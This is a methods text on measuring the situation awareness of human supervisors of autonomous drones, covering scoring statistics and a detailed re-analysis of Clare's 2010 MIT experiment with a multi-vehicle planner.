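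The re-designation task covers only a small part of the mission, and Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, measured chat answers as well as re-designation. Michael Vidulich, in the 1995 volume, described a broader way to measure actions. His Global Implicit Measure, then still under development, would check many actions against the rules of the mission at every moment of a simulated air battle. For example, the item for target selection would score 1 at each moment when the pilot had the correct target selected and 0 otherwise, and these scores would be averaged over time.

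This measure would be harder to use with autonomous drones. A check such as "Is every drone with a low battery flying home?" would usually score 1 even if the supervisor were asleep, because the drones fly home by themselves. A label that should stay "unknown" would also score 1 throughout while the supervisor slept. The measure would have to be limited to actions that only the supervisor can take, such as relabelling contact 5 or sending another drone to cover the east.

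## Scoring the answers and the reclassifications

A supervisor who answers six of eight probe questions correctly scores 75 percent, and so does one who relabels three of four contacts correctly. Both percentages come from very few responses, and neither shows what kind of mistakes the supervisor made. Researchers need to know how much chance could have affected a score and whether two people with the same score made the same mistakes.

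### Proportion correct

The simplest score for probe questions is the proportion of correct answers, *p*. If the answers are independent, its standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where *n* is the number of answers. This is roughly how far the score is likely to fall from the one the supervisor would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score of 75 percent, it is 31 percentage points with two questions, 15 with eight and 10 with twenty.

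Two questions allow only three scores: 0, 50 and 100 percent. If one supervisor would get 75 percent right in the long run and another 95 percent, they would tie on two questions 54 percent of the time, and the less aware supervisor would score higher 6 percent of the time. The standard error formula also fails at the extremes. It gives a standard error of zero for two right answers out of two, although someone guessing at random would get two yes/no questions right one time in four.

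Researchers sometimes convert totals into percentage changes. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* gave one point for each correct answer, up to 30 per trial, and reported the percentage change from one trial to the next. Percentage changes exaggerate the gains of people who start with low scores. Going from 10 points to 15 is a 50 percent improvement, while going from 20 to 25 is a 25 percent improvement, though both are gains of five points. The paper also plots the change among people whose first score was below average. Such a group tends to improve even without training, because some of its members were just unlucky the first time. Its gain is therefore little evidence that the training worked unless researchers compare it with the gain of an untrained group chosen in the same way.

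### Correcting for guesses

If *g* is the chance of a lucky answer, the usual correction is

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g).

With four options, *g* is 0.25, and a raw score of 70 percent becomes 60 percent. With yes/no questions, *g* is 0.5, so the beginners' raw score of 87 percent in the 2026 air traffic control experiment would become 74 percent.

The correction assumes that people either know the answer or pick at random, but many guesses are better than random. A supervisor who can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of being right.

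Skipped questions can also distort scores that are corrected for guessing. Suppose two supervisors each know the answers to four of eight yes/no questions. One guesses the rest and gets two right by chance, for a raw score of 75 percent and a corrected score of 50 percent. The other skips the rest, which count as wrong, for a raw score of 50 percent and a corrected score of zero. Researchers should either require an answer to every question or apply the correction only to attempted questions and report how many were skipped.

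Correcting for guesses divides the standard error by 1 − *g*, where *g* is the probability of guessing correctly, so the standard error doubles for yes/no questions. When both groups answer the same yes/no questions, the difference between their scores also doubles, so the correction doesn't make the comparison any clearer. It is more useful for putting yes/no and four-option questions on a common scale.

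### True and false statements

When they are unsure, some people tend to accept a statement and others tend to reject it. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a false statement is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection.

In the sea search, two supervisors might each judge ten true and ten false statements, such as "Drone 4 is searching the west":

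| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Supervisor B | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The last two columns come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The first measure, d′, shows how well a person discriminates between true and false statements, and is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, *c*, shows which answer they lean toward, and is negative if they tend to say "true".

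Supervisor A leans strongly towards "true", while B is close to neutral, so A may act on things that are not happening. With only ten statements of each kind, the difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.9, far larger than the difference itself, which is 0.25. The difference in leaning is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real.

McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, found the same pattern in a military exercise. Teams from five nations worked together online for two weeks on a fictional crisis, and every two hours they judged five statements about it. Forty-five people judged at least 100 statements each. One team accepted 81 percent of the true statements, against an average of 68 percent for the other four, but it also accepted 45 percent of the false ones, the highest rate of any team. Scoring only the true statements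 would have made that team look the best informed, but all five teams were right about 71 percent of the time, and their average d′ ranged only from 1.1 to 1.3.

This scoring works only if the wording of the statements doesn't reveal which are true. McGuinness had people who knew nothing about the exercise guess which statements were true, and reworded any that contained a clue. Adding "not" to a true statement, for example, often produces an obviously false one.

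### QASA and SACRI

A d′ can't be calculated for someone who accepts every true statement or rejects every false one, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. Researchers can get round this by adjusting the proportions slightly, but the result then depends on the adjustment. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, prefer a measure called A′. When the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate,

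A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

A person who can't tell true from false scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Supervisors A and B would score 0.77 and 0.73. Edgar and colleagues favour A′ because it resembles percent correct and performs better in small samples, though they acknowledge that no measure is ideal. Their companion measure of leaning can't be calculated when someone makes no errors.

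The researchers regard 20 statements per scenario as the absolute minimum, because with fewer, a few answers can change both scores a lot. They also use the answers to find bad statements. When 35 firefighters judged 42 statements about a simulated factory fire, only about 10 percent gave the answer marked as correct for "There was only a small amount of storage". Guessing would have produced about 50 percent, so the firefighters had probably understood "small" differently from the officer who wrote the statement. The researchers removed it, along with ten others that experts had rated as unimportant or disagreed about. Researchers should set the rules for removing statements before they collect the answers, or they may drop the ones that spoil their result.

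QASA can also follow awareness over time. In one experiment, 64 people judged whether each of 104 abstract pictures belonged to a category, which they had to work out from feedback. The category changed halfway through without warning. The researchers calculated the scores from the latest 20 answers and moved this window forward four answers at a time. Scores fell after the change, as expected. They then recovered among people who ended the experiment leaning towards "true", but not among those leaning towards "false". The researchers formed these two groups after looking at the data, and the difference in their final awareness scores was only just significant (p = 0.049). It was not significant in a second experiment, which used street scenes. A window of 20 answers blurs sudden changes, because it includes answers from before the change until 20 new ones have replaced them.

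SACRI, the nuclear control-room inventory, applies the same scoring to questions about whether a reading has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Collier and Follesø explain in Garland and Endsley's volume that an operator scores a hit by reporting a significant change that the plant log confirms, and a false alarm by reporting a change that did not happen. The researchers then calculate A′ from the hits and false alarms. In one of their studies, scores fell after a fault began (p < 0.05).

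Researchers who use this method have to decide how large a change must be to count as significant, and how to score an operator who notices that a water level has changed but gets the direction wrong. Counting that answer as a hit would give credit for a dangerous mistake, so it is better to count it separately.

### Confidence in the answers

In both QUASA and QASA, people also rate their confidence in each answer. Subtracting the proportion of correct answers from the average confidence shows whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Overconfident people are less likely to check the map before acting. McGuinness cites a driving study in which older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones but distinctly overconfident.

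The confidence and accuracy scales have to match. All five teams in the military exercise appeared underconfident, and the team that accepted the most statements had an average confidence of about 45 percent, 26 points below its accuracy. But a guess at a true/false statement has a 50 percent chance of being right, and McGuinness had told people to mark guesses as "very low". At least part of the apparent underconfidence therefore came from converting the verbal ratings into numbers that went below 50 percent. The driving study avoided this by using a scale from 50 to 100 percent.

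### Response times

With live probes, researchers usually average the response times of correct answers only. Most answers are quick and a few are very slow, so the mean can be misleading. If a supervisor takes 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 seconds, the mean is 6 seconds, longer than four of the five answers. Researchers can instead use the median, which is 3 seconds here, or take logarithms before averaging, which reduces the effect of the slowest answer without ignoring it.

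Averaging response times over correct answers only can make a well-informed supervisor look slow. Suppose two people answer the easy questions correctly in 3 seconds, but only one can answer the hard ones, in 9 seconds. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the person who knows more averages 6 seconds and the other averages 3. Comparing times question by question removes most of this distortion.

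People can also gain speed by giving up accuracy. If supervisors take 4 seconds and get 95 percent right with the old map, but take 3 seconds and get 80 percent right with the new one, the new map may only have led them to answer too soon. Researchers should always report accuracy alongside response times. They can call the new map better if it improves either speed or accuracy without harming the other.

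### Which contacts to count

The score for a reclassification task depends on which contacts the researcher counts. In a version of the sea search, the four contacts that need new labels could stay off the map until a drone finds them. One supervisor might find all four and correct two, while another finds one and corrects it. The first supervisor scores 50% either way, but the second scores 25% if all four contacts count and 100% if only the contact that supervisor found counts.

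| | Found | Corrected | Score by contacts found | Score by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Second supervisor | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |

Each way of counting puts a different supervisor ahead. Counting only the contacts a supervisor found, as Clare did at MIT, measures awareness more fairly, because nobody can relabel an object that isn't on the map. But the second supervisor's perfect score is based on a single label, and one contact is easier to track than four. A supervisor who finds none has no score, so leaving such people out may remove those who did worst.

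Counting all four contacts gives every supervisor the same denominator, but the score then depends on success in searching as well as on awareness. It equals the proportion of contacts found multiplied by the proportion of those corrected, which is 1 × 0.5 for the first supervisor and 0.25 × 1 for the second. Researchers should report both proportions so that readers can see why a score is low.

Group averages have the same problem because they give a person with one contact as much weight as a person with four. The average of 50 and 100 percent is 75 percent, although the two supervisors together corrected only three of the five contacts they found, or 60 percent. If the test is meant to measure only awareness, the simplest solution is to put all the contacts on the map at the start, as in the original sea search.

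### Missed, wrong and needless changes

Even with the same contacts for everyone, one percentage can cover quite different behaviour. In the original mission, the reports identify two rafts and two pieces of debris, and two other contacts should stay "unknown". These three supervisors all get two of the four changes right:

| | Correct changes | Omissions | Wrong changes | Needless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
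| Changes two labels, both correctly | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes all four, but calls the debris rafts | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Calls all six contacts rafts | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An omission is a contact left as "unknown" after a report has identified it. A wrong change shows that the supervisor acted, but on a mistaken belief or a guess. A needless change gives a label to a contact that nobody has identified. If needless changes are common, some of the correct changes were probably lucky guesses.

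The method that *FleetScape* used for lists of items would divide the number of correct changes by the number of contacts that needed a change or received one. The three supervisors would then score 2/4, 2/4 and 2/6. The third supervisor gets a lower score, but missing the debris reports scores the same as misreading them. Reporting the four counts takes little more space and shows that difference.

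The log should also record the time of each change. A supervisor who labels contact 5 a raft at minute 15, ten minutes before the report, ends with the correct label but had no evidence for it at the time. Researchers should count such a change as needless and leave the contact out of the score for acting on reports.

### Time to correction

Corrections should be timed, because two supervisors who correct the same labels may do so at very different speeds. The clock should start once the contact is on the map and the report has been delivered, since that is when the supervisor can first make the correction. If the supervisor enters a wrong label, the clock should keep running, because the contact is still uncorrected.

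A contact that nobody corrects has no correction time, and leaving such contacts out of the average can reverse a result. Suppose researchers follow four contacts for ten minutes with each of two maps. With the old map, supervisors correct three contacts after 1, 2 and 3 minutes and never correct the fourth. With the new map, they correct the same three just as quickly and the fourth after 8 minutes. The average correction time is 2 minutes with the old map and 3.5 with the new one, so the new map looks worse even though it helped supervisors correct one more contact.

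Replacing the missing time with the average of the others leaves the old map at 2 minutes. *Survival analysis* (2014) examined this practice in tests of how quickly drivers spot hazards on film. Using simulated and real data, the researchers found that common ways of filling in missing responses underestimate the true times. They suggest this may explain why only some studies found experienced drivers faster than beginners.

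They recommend survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each contact, the researchers record a time and whether the supervisor corrected it. If nobody corrected the contact, the time is how long the researchers followed it. Statisticians call this time censored because any correction would have come later.

The standard estimate, called the Kaplan-Meier estimate, is easy to calculate by hand. In an example with five contacts, supervisors correct one contact 1 minute after the report about it and another after 2 minutes. The mission ends 4 minutes after the report about a third, which is still uncorrected. Supervisors correct a fourth after 6 minutes, and the fifth is still uncorrected after 10.

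1. After the first correction, 4/5 of the contacts remain uncorrected.
2. After the second, 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 remain.
3. At 4 minutes, one contact drops out of the calculation, leaving two to follow.
4. At 6 minutes, supervisors correct one of those two, so 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10 remain.

An estimated 30 percent of contacts would still be uncorrected after ten minutes. Counting the contact with only 4 minutes of data as a failure would raise the estimate to 40 percent, and discarding it would lower the estimate to 25 percent. The method assumes that contacts observed for less time would have been corrected at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable if the reports arrived late, but not if the researcher ended the mission early because the supervisor was struggling.

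With more data, researchers can also estimate how likely a supervisor is to correct a contact in each minute if it is still uncorrected. The Psychonomic Society's *What’s hiding in your reaction time data?* describes this kind of analysis for people searching a screen for a target. In the sea search, the analysis could show whether a new map helps supervisors act on a report at once or helps them later correct contacts they had left uncorrected.

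### How many answers a comparison needs

To compare two groups, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they want to be able to detect. Suppose they expect 75 percent correct with the old map and 95 percent with the new one. With a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

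 = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.0475) / 0.04 ≈ 46

independent answers. This falls within the 30 to 60 answers per question that Endsley found adequate, but a difference of 20 points is large. Telling 75 percent from 85 would take about 247 answers per group.

Answers from one person are not independent. A supervisor who is alert, experienced or good with maps will tend to get many questions right, so a second answer from that person adds less information than an answer from someone new. If each person gives *m* answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the total has to increase by a factor of

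1 + (m − 1)r.

| Answers per person (m) | Factor at r = 0.1 | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 51 | 26 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 134 | 7 |

Asking more questions greatly reduces the number of people needed, but the seven people in the last row are too few to show how much people differ, so one unusual supervisor could change the result. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the number to about eight, and *r* is only a guess. The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful near 100 percent, because 46 answers at 95 percent correct contain only two or three errors. A more conservative version of the formula gives about 56 independent answers instead of 46.

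Correlation between answers hinders comparisons of groups, but researchers need it to tell individuals apart. At *r* = 0.1, lasting differences between people account for 18 percent of the variation in scores based on two questions and 69 percent in scores based on twenty. Edgar and colleagues found practically no correlation between answers to their 42 statements about the factory fire, and they leave open whether there should be any. But a total score from those statements would be a poor way to judge which firefighters were more aware, even if the group's average was precise.

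### Analysing several answers from each person

In 1995, Endsley advised transforming the proportions with an arcsine function, which makes their variation more even, and then using analysis of variance. *Flexibility in data interpretation* notes that methodologists now recommend mixed logistic models for right-or-wrong answers over analysis of variance, with or without the transformation. Analysis of variance on proportions can produce impossible results. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of an average of 90 percent with a confidence interval from 65 to 115.

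A mixed logistic model predicts the chance *p* that a particular person will answer a particular question correctly:

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + effect of the map + person + question.

The left side can take any value, but *p* stays between 0 and 1. The "person" term raises or lowers all of one supervisor's answers together, and the "question" term does the same for everyone's answers to one question. The model estimates how widely these terms vary, so 20 answers from one alert supervisor don't count as evidence from 20 people.

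*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* used such a model for 18 answers from each of its 30 participants. The person term had a standard deviation of 0.46. With that spread, if an average participant had an 80 percent chance of answering correctly, about two-thirds of participants would have a chance between 72 and 86 percent. The standard deviation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between answers from the same person on the model's scale, and less between the answers themselves. The value of 0.1 in the table is therefore a fairly cautious assumption, at least for a task like that one.

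The model also included a term for which of the three stops an answer came from, but the software estimated the variation between stops as exactly zero and gave a warning, because three stops are too few to estimate it. The model had no term for the individual question, although the headset's advantage came largely from one question about where the robot was. Letting the difference between displays vary by question would probably have weakened the evidence that the advantage extends to other questions about the robot.

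Very high scores can make an ordinary mixed model fail. If everyone using the new map answers a question correctly, the best estimate of the map's effect is infinite. *The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers' referential expressions* reports this problem in a condition where one type of phrase never appeared. It uses a Bayesian version of the model instead, which keeps the estimates finite by assuming in advance that enormous effects are unlikely. This model would also suit live probes, where accuracy is often close to 100%.

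Two missions by the same person are not independent results, so they need the same care as repeated questions. Some tests in Clare's MIT study, for example, used 60 missions from 30 people.

### Keeping the scores separate

An average can hide changes in its parts. In FleetScape, the average score for mission progress fell only from 0.76 with five drones to 0.70 with fifteen. Over the same range, the comprehension score, which measured how well pilots could say how many buildings had finished surfaces, fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while the perception score rose.

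Results for individual questions can show where a display helps, but testing each question separately raises the risk of false positives. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) tested whether vibrations could inform drivers of autonomous cars about the road while the drivers did something else. Across its eleven perception questions, the evidence for an effect ranged from very strong for a question about an accident (p < 0.001) to none for a question about road construction (p > 0.99). Even if there were no real effects, about one in twenty such tests would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

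Combining probe and reclassification results into one score loses even more information. Suppose one supervisor answers 90 percent of the questions correctly but makes half of the label changes, while another does the reverse. Both average 70 percent, but the first may need an easier label menu or fewer urgent tasks, while the second may be following reports about contacts and losing track of the drones.

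Averaging the two scores also gives them unequal influence. With four contacts and twenty questions, one more correct label adds 12.5 points to the combined score, while one more correct answer adds only 2.5. If a programme requires a single figure, researchers should choose the weights before they see the results and report both original scores beside it.

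## A worked case: the MIT multi-vehicle experiment

Clare's 2010 experiment at MIT used both probe questions and a reclassification task on the same people. Supervisors of four simulated vehicles answered factual questions in a chat window and relabelled targets when new intelligence arrived. Those who could set several goals at once for the automated planner scored highest on both measures. But the scores are based on very few answers, and a badly designed button changed some of the labels.

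### The simulation

The experiment used the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS). People have also used its displays to control small real vehicles. One person supervises a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area of land and sea for ten hidden targets, follow the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. The targets are tanks and boats that move slowly along set paths.

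The supervisor can't give a task to a particular vehicle. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, the 2012 journal paper by Clare, Cummings and colleagues on the same experiment, describes how the vehicles divide the work. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder gets it. The supervisor can add areas to search, and can accept, reject or modify the schedules that the planner proposes. A button flashes when the planner finds a schedule at least 5 percent better than the current one. Only the supervisor can identify a target or approve an attack.

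Thirty students and researchers at MIT took part, only one of whom had military experience. They worked through a slide tutorial, practised for 15 minutes and had to get four out of five questions right on a quiz. Each then ran two 20-minute missions, in an order that varied from person to person. In the standard mission, the instructions were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the dynamic mission, new instructions arrived every five minutes:

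| Minute | Instructions in the dynamic mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | Search as much of the area as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Do not destroy hostile targets. |
| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west, then track known targets. Do not destroy hostile targets. |
| 10 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

### Three ways to control the planner

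The purpose of the experiment was to find out whether supervisors work better with a planner when they can change its goals. There were five possible goals: covering new ground, carrying out the supervisor's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Clare divided the participants into three groups of ten:

- The **fixed group** could not change the goals. The planner tried to assign as many tasks as possible, giving more weight to urgent ones, and to keep travel times short.
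- The **radio group** chose one goal at a time, using radio buttons.
- The **checkbox group** could choose any combination of the five.

When the supervisor chose a goal, the planner gave it a weight of 1. Unchosen goals got a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which got 0 so that the planner would not schedule attacks against the supervisor's wishes.

### The two awareness scores

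The first score was the percentage of correct replies to mission questions sent through the chat window. The second came from a reclassification task. Four of the ten targets were labeled "unknown" when the vehicles found them. Later chat messages gave intelligence, based on map position, that two of the four were friendly and two were hostile. The supervisor then had to right-click each target and change its label. Clare divided the number of correct changes by the number of unknown targets the supervisor had found.

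These are the chat results:

| Group | Standard: mean | Median | Standard deviation | Dynamic: mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 100% | 35.0 | 70% | 50% | 25.8 |
| Radio | 75% | 75% | 26.4 | 85% | 100% | 33.7 |
| Checkbox | 95% | 100% | 15.8 | 95% | 100% | 15.8 |

And these are the results for relabelling, which the thesis calls re-designation:

| Group | Standard: mean | Median | Standard deviation | Dynamic: mean | Median | Standard deviation |
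|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40.0% | 33.3% | 29.6 | 46.7% | 45.9% | 45.8 |
| Radio | 62.5% | 66.7% | 20.9 | 76.7% | 87.5% | 28.2 |
| Checkbox | 65.0% | 66.7% | 11.0 | 90.0% | 100% | 17.5 |

Clare compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups rank higher. The groups differed in chat accuracy (χ² = 6.167, p = 0.046) and more clearly in relabelling (χ² = 10.392, p = 0.006). In pairwise comparisons, the checkbox group beat the fixed group on both measures, while the radio group beat it only at relabelling.

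Even so, the groups did not differ significantly over the whole mission in how much area they searched (p = 0.712), how many targets they found (p = 0.165) or how much of the time they kept targets tracked (p = 0.160). With ten people per group, that doesn't show that they performed equally well. In the standard mission, for example, the fixed group found 72 percent of the targets, compared with 87 percent for the radio group and 84 percent for the checkbox group.

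The groups also differed in narrower ways. The radio group found the most targets in the first five minutes of the dynamic mission, when searching was the top priority. But three of its members destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did.

### How few answers there were

The chat scores, including the 95 percent, probably come from two questions per mission. In the dynamic mission, Clare reports reply times for questions at 235 and 1,104 seconds. With two questions, each person can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent, so it is possible to work back from the published averages to the individual scores. The counts below were reconstructed this way and are not reported in the thesis.

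Take the fixed group in the standard mission. A mean of 80 percent for ten people is 16 correct answers out of 20. There are three ways to get this:

| Both right | One right | None right | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 25.8 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 42.2 |

The published standard deviation is 35.0, so the second row must be right. Doing the same for the other five cells and adding the two missions together gives these totals:

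| Group | Missions with both right | One right | None right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11 | 8 | 1 | 30 of 40 |
| Radio | 13 | 6 | 1 | 32 of 40 |
| Checkbox | 18 | 2 | 0 | 38 of 40 |

Running the Kruskal–Wallis test on these counts gives exactly the published value, 6.167, so the reconstruction is very likely correct. The checkbox and fixed groups differ by eight answers in total. If one person in the fixed group had answered one more question correctly, raising their score from 50 to 100 percent, the p-value would have risen from 0.046 to 0.077.

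The counts also settle a disagreement between the two publications. The thesis gives p = 0.013 for the checkbox group against the fixed group, and p = 0.057 against the radio group. The 2012 paper by Clare and colleagues has these values the other way round. The reconstructed scores agree with the thesis. A reader who has only the paper would wrongly conclude that the checkbox group answered questions significantly better than the radio group.

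The relabelling scores can be worked out in a similar way, because each is a fraction of at most four targets. This is again a reconstruction, showing how many of the ten people in each cell got each score:

| Group and mission | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, standard | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Radio, standard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
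| Checkbox, standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed, dynamic | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Radio, dynamic | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Checkbox, dynamic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

These scores reproduce the published test value of 10.392 and all three pairwise p-values. Only two published figures don't match exactly. One standard deviation comes out as 28.3 instead of 28.2, and one median as 45.8 percent instead of 45.9.

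Unlike the averages, this table shows that all six scores of zero came from the fixed group. Four of them were in the dynamic mission, where three other members of the group relabelled everything correctly. The table also shows that only two of the 30 people got every label right in the standard mission, compared with 15 in the dynamic mission.

### Thirty people, sixty missions

The Kruskal–Wallis tests treated the 60 missions as if 60 different people had run them, although each person contributed two scores. Correcting for a correlation of *r* between a person's two scores divides the test statistic by roughly 1 + *r*. The chat result stops being significant at the 0.05 level once *r* passes 0.03, and the true correlation could easily be higher. The relabelling result stays significant until *r* reaches about 0.73.

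Another way round the problem is to test each mission separately, so that each person counts only once. The reconstructed scores give these p-values:

| | Both missions together | Standard only | Dynamic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat accuracy | 0.046 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| Relabelling | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

The higher values show that the evidence from relabelling is stronger than the evidence from the questions. They don't refute the original finding, because halving the data would weaken the evidence for even a real effect.

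The number of tests is a further problem. Clare counted about 36 in the thesis, so about two could be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Clare calculated that a result would need a p-value below 0.0014 to allow for this, and neither awareness result comes close. Clare reported this correction but still treated results below 0.05 as findings.

That threshold is strict, and someone interested only in awareness might correct for two tests instead of 36. The threshold would then be 0.025, which the relabelling result meets but the chat result doesn't. Correcting for only two tests would be more convincing if awareness had been the main question from the start, but none of the thesis's six hypotheses concerned it. They covered performance, efficiency, following instructions, workload, replanning time and satisfaction.

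### One chat window for everything

Supervisors received the awareness questions, intelligence about unknown targets, changes of instructions and requests to search particular areas through the same chat window. A supervisor who paid little attention to it would do badly on both awareness measures, even while following the vehicles closely on the map. Agreement between the two scores is therefore weaker evidence than if the measures had used separate channels.

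Clare also used reply times in the chat window to measure workload. In the dynamic mission, the averages were:

| Question | Fixed | Radio | Checkbox | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 235 seconds | 21.8 s | 8.9 s | 8.8 s | 0.001 |
| At 1,104 seconds | 11.5 s | 10.2 s | 6.2 s | 0.048 |

The experiment thus used the same replies twice, taking their speed as a measure of workload and their accuracy as a measure of awareness. The checkbox group's quick and correct replies may mean that its members had attention to spare and understood the mission well. But people who simply watched the chat window more than the map would have replied just as quickly and correctly, and Cummings had already seen people give chat priority in her missile experiment.

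This difficulty also arose in a later experiment on the same simulator. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) tested 48 people and showed half of them a performance graph with a very demanding reference line. That half replied faster to a chat question near the end of the mission, although they had less confidence in their own performance. One explanation Clare offers is that frustration with the mission led them to fixate on the chat window.

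It is also hard to judge what the 2010 questions tested. The thesis describes them only as covering "aspects of the mission". Its appendices include the timed instructions and the training quiz, but not the awareness questions or the intelligence messages. Hart, using the same simulator, asked how many targets the vehicles had found, which a supervisor could answer by counting symbols on the map. If Clare's questions were similar, a correct reply may show only that the person bothered to count.

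The missing times matter for relabelling because the intelligence identified moving targets by their position. A supervisor who read a message two minutes late would have found it harder to match the message to the right target. Any message that arrived before the vehicles had found its target would also have tested memory, but it is unclear whether this happened.

### The button that changed labels

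For the first ten minutes of the dynamic mission, the instructions forbade destroying hostile targets. The radio and checkbox groups could turn off the goal of destroying them, but the fixed group could not, so its planner kept proposing attacks. Each proposal opened a window where the participant could only approve the attack or press a button marked "Cancel: Redesignate to Unknown". The button stopped the attack but also changed the target's label from "hostile" to "unknown".

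Clare had trained the fixed group to use this button, and it was the answer to one of the quiz questions. All ten members pressed it, nine of them at least twice. The other two groups pressed it once between them. Some people in the fixed group never changed the labels back, which Clare blamed on poor design and training. The thesis therefore left out the fixed group's results for destroying targets in this mission but kept its relabelling scores.

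The button could have lowered those scores in several ways. Suppose a supervisor in the fixed group reads at minute 4 that an unknown target is hostile, and relabels it at once. The planner proposes an attack, the supervisor presses the button as trained, and the target goes back to "unknown". If the score depended on the label at the end of the mission, this prompt and correct response would count as a failure, while someone who read the message after minute 10 would not lose credit this way. The button also added "unknown" targets to the map, which people could confuse with the original four. Supervisors may also have learned from using it that "unknown" was a safe label for anything they were not allowed to attack.

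The attack windows may also explain why the fixed group was so slow to answer the question at 235 seconds, when the ban was in force. Someone who has to deal with a window first will reply late, no matter how much they know about the mission.

The faulty button cannot explain the whole result. In the standard mission, the instructions allowed attacks from the start, so the fixed group had no reason to press it. That group still relabelled only 40 percent of its unknown targets, compared with 62.5 and 65 percent for the others. This difference is the experiment's best evidence that control over the planner's goals mattered, because it doesn't depend on the button and counts each person once. The p-value was 0.031, with ten people per group.

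### The difference between the missions

People relabelled more accurately in the dynamic mission than in the standard one (p = 0.013), and the thesis reports higher awareness under changing instructions as a finding. Clare suggested that the changes reminded people of their goals, but noted that the targets had different positions and paths in the two missions, so one may have been harder than the other.

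The reconstructed scores favour the second explanation. In the standard mission, everyone in the checkbox group scored 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4, as they would if each had missed just one target. Perhaps one message was unclear or arrived at a bad time. Chat accuracy was the same in both missions, with 50 of 60 answers correct in each.

The 2013 experiment adds to the suspicion. Both of its missions had changing instructions, and the planned difference between them was a two-minute delay in a graph of how much area the vehicles had searched. Relabelling accuracy was 71.4 percent without the delay and 52.6 percent with it, and Clare wrote that the reason was "not immediately clear". The graph has little to do with relabelling targets. The gap was similar in the 2010 experiment, where accuracy across the three groups averaged 71 percent in the dynamic mission and 56 percent in the standard one. If the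 2013 experiment reused the two sets of targets and messages from 2010, and always paired the harder set with the delay, the difference in difficulty would explain both gaps. The 2013 thesis does mention that the chat messages differed between each person's two missions.

### The authors' explanation

Clare argued that the checkboxes improved awareness in two ways. Supervisors had to keep track of changes in the mission to set the goals well, which would help them perceive what was happening. Choosing the goals also helped them foresee what the vehicles would do under a new plan. In the 2012 paper, Clare and colleagues attributed the result to "operator engagement": people who could influence the planner managed the mission's goals more actively.

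This explanation is reasonable and agrees with the older finding that people lose awareness when they only monitor automation. If it is right, the benefit should be larger when the instructions keep changing, because people then have more reason to adjust the goals. The checkbox group's lead over the fixed group was larger in the dynamic mission, at 25 points rather than 15 for chat and 43 rather than 25 for relabelling. However, the chat leads amount to five answers and three, and the button had probably lowered the fixed group's relabelling scores.

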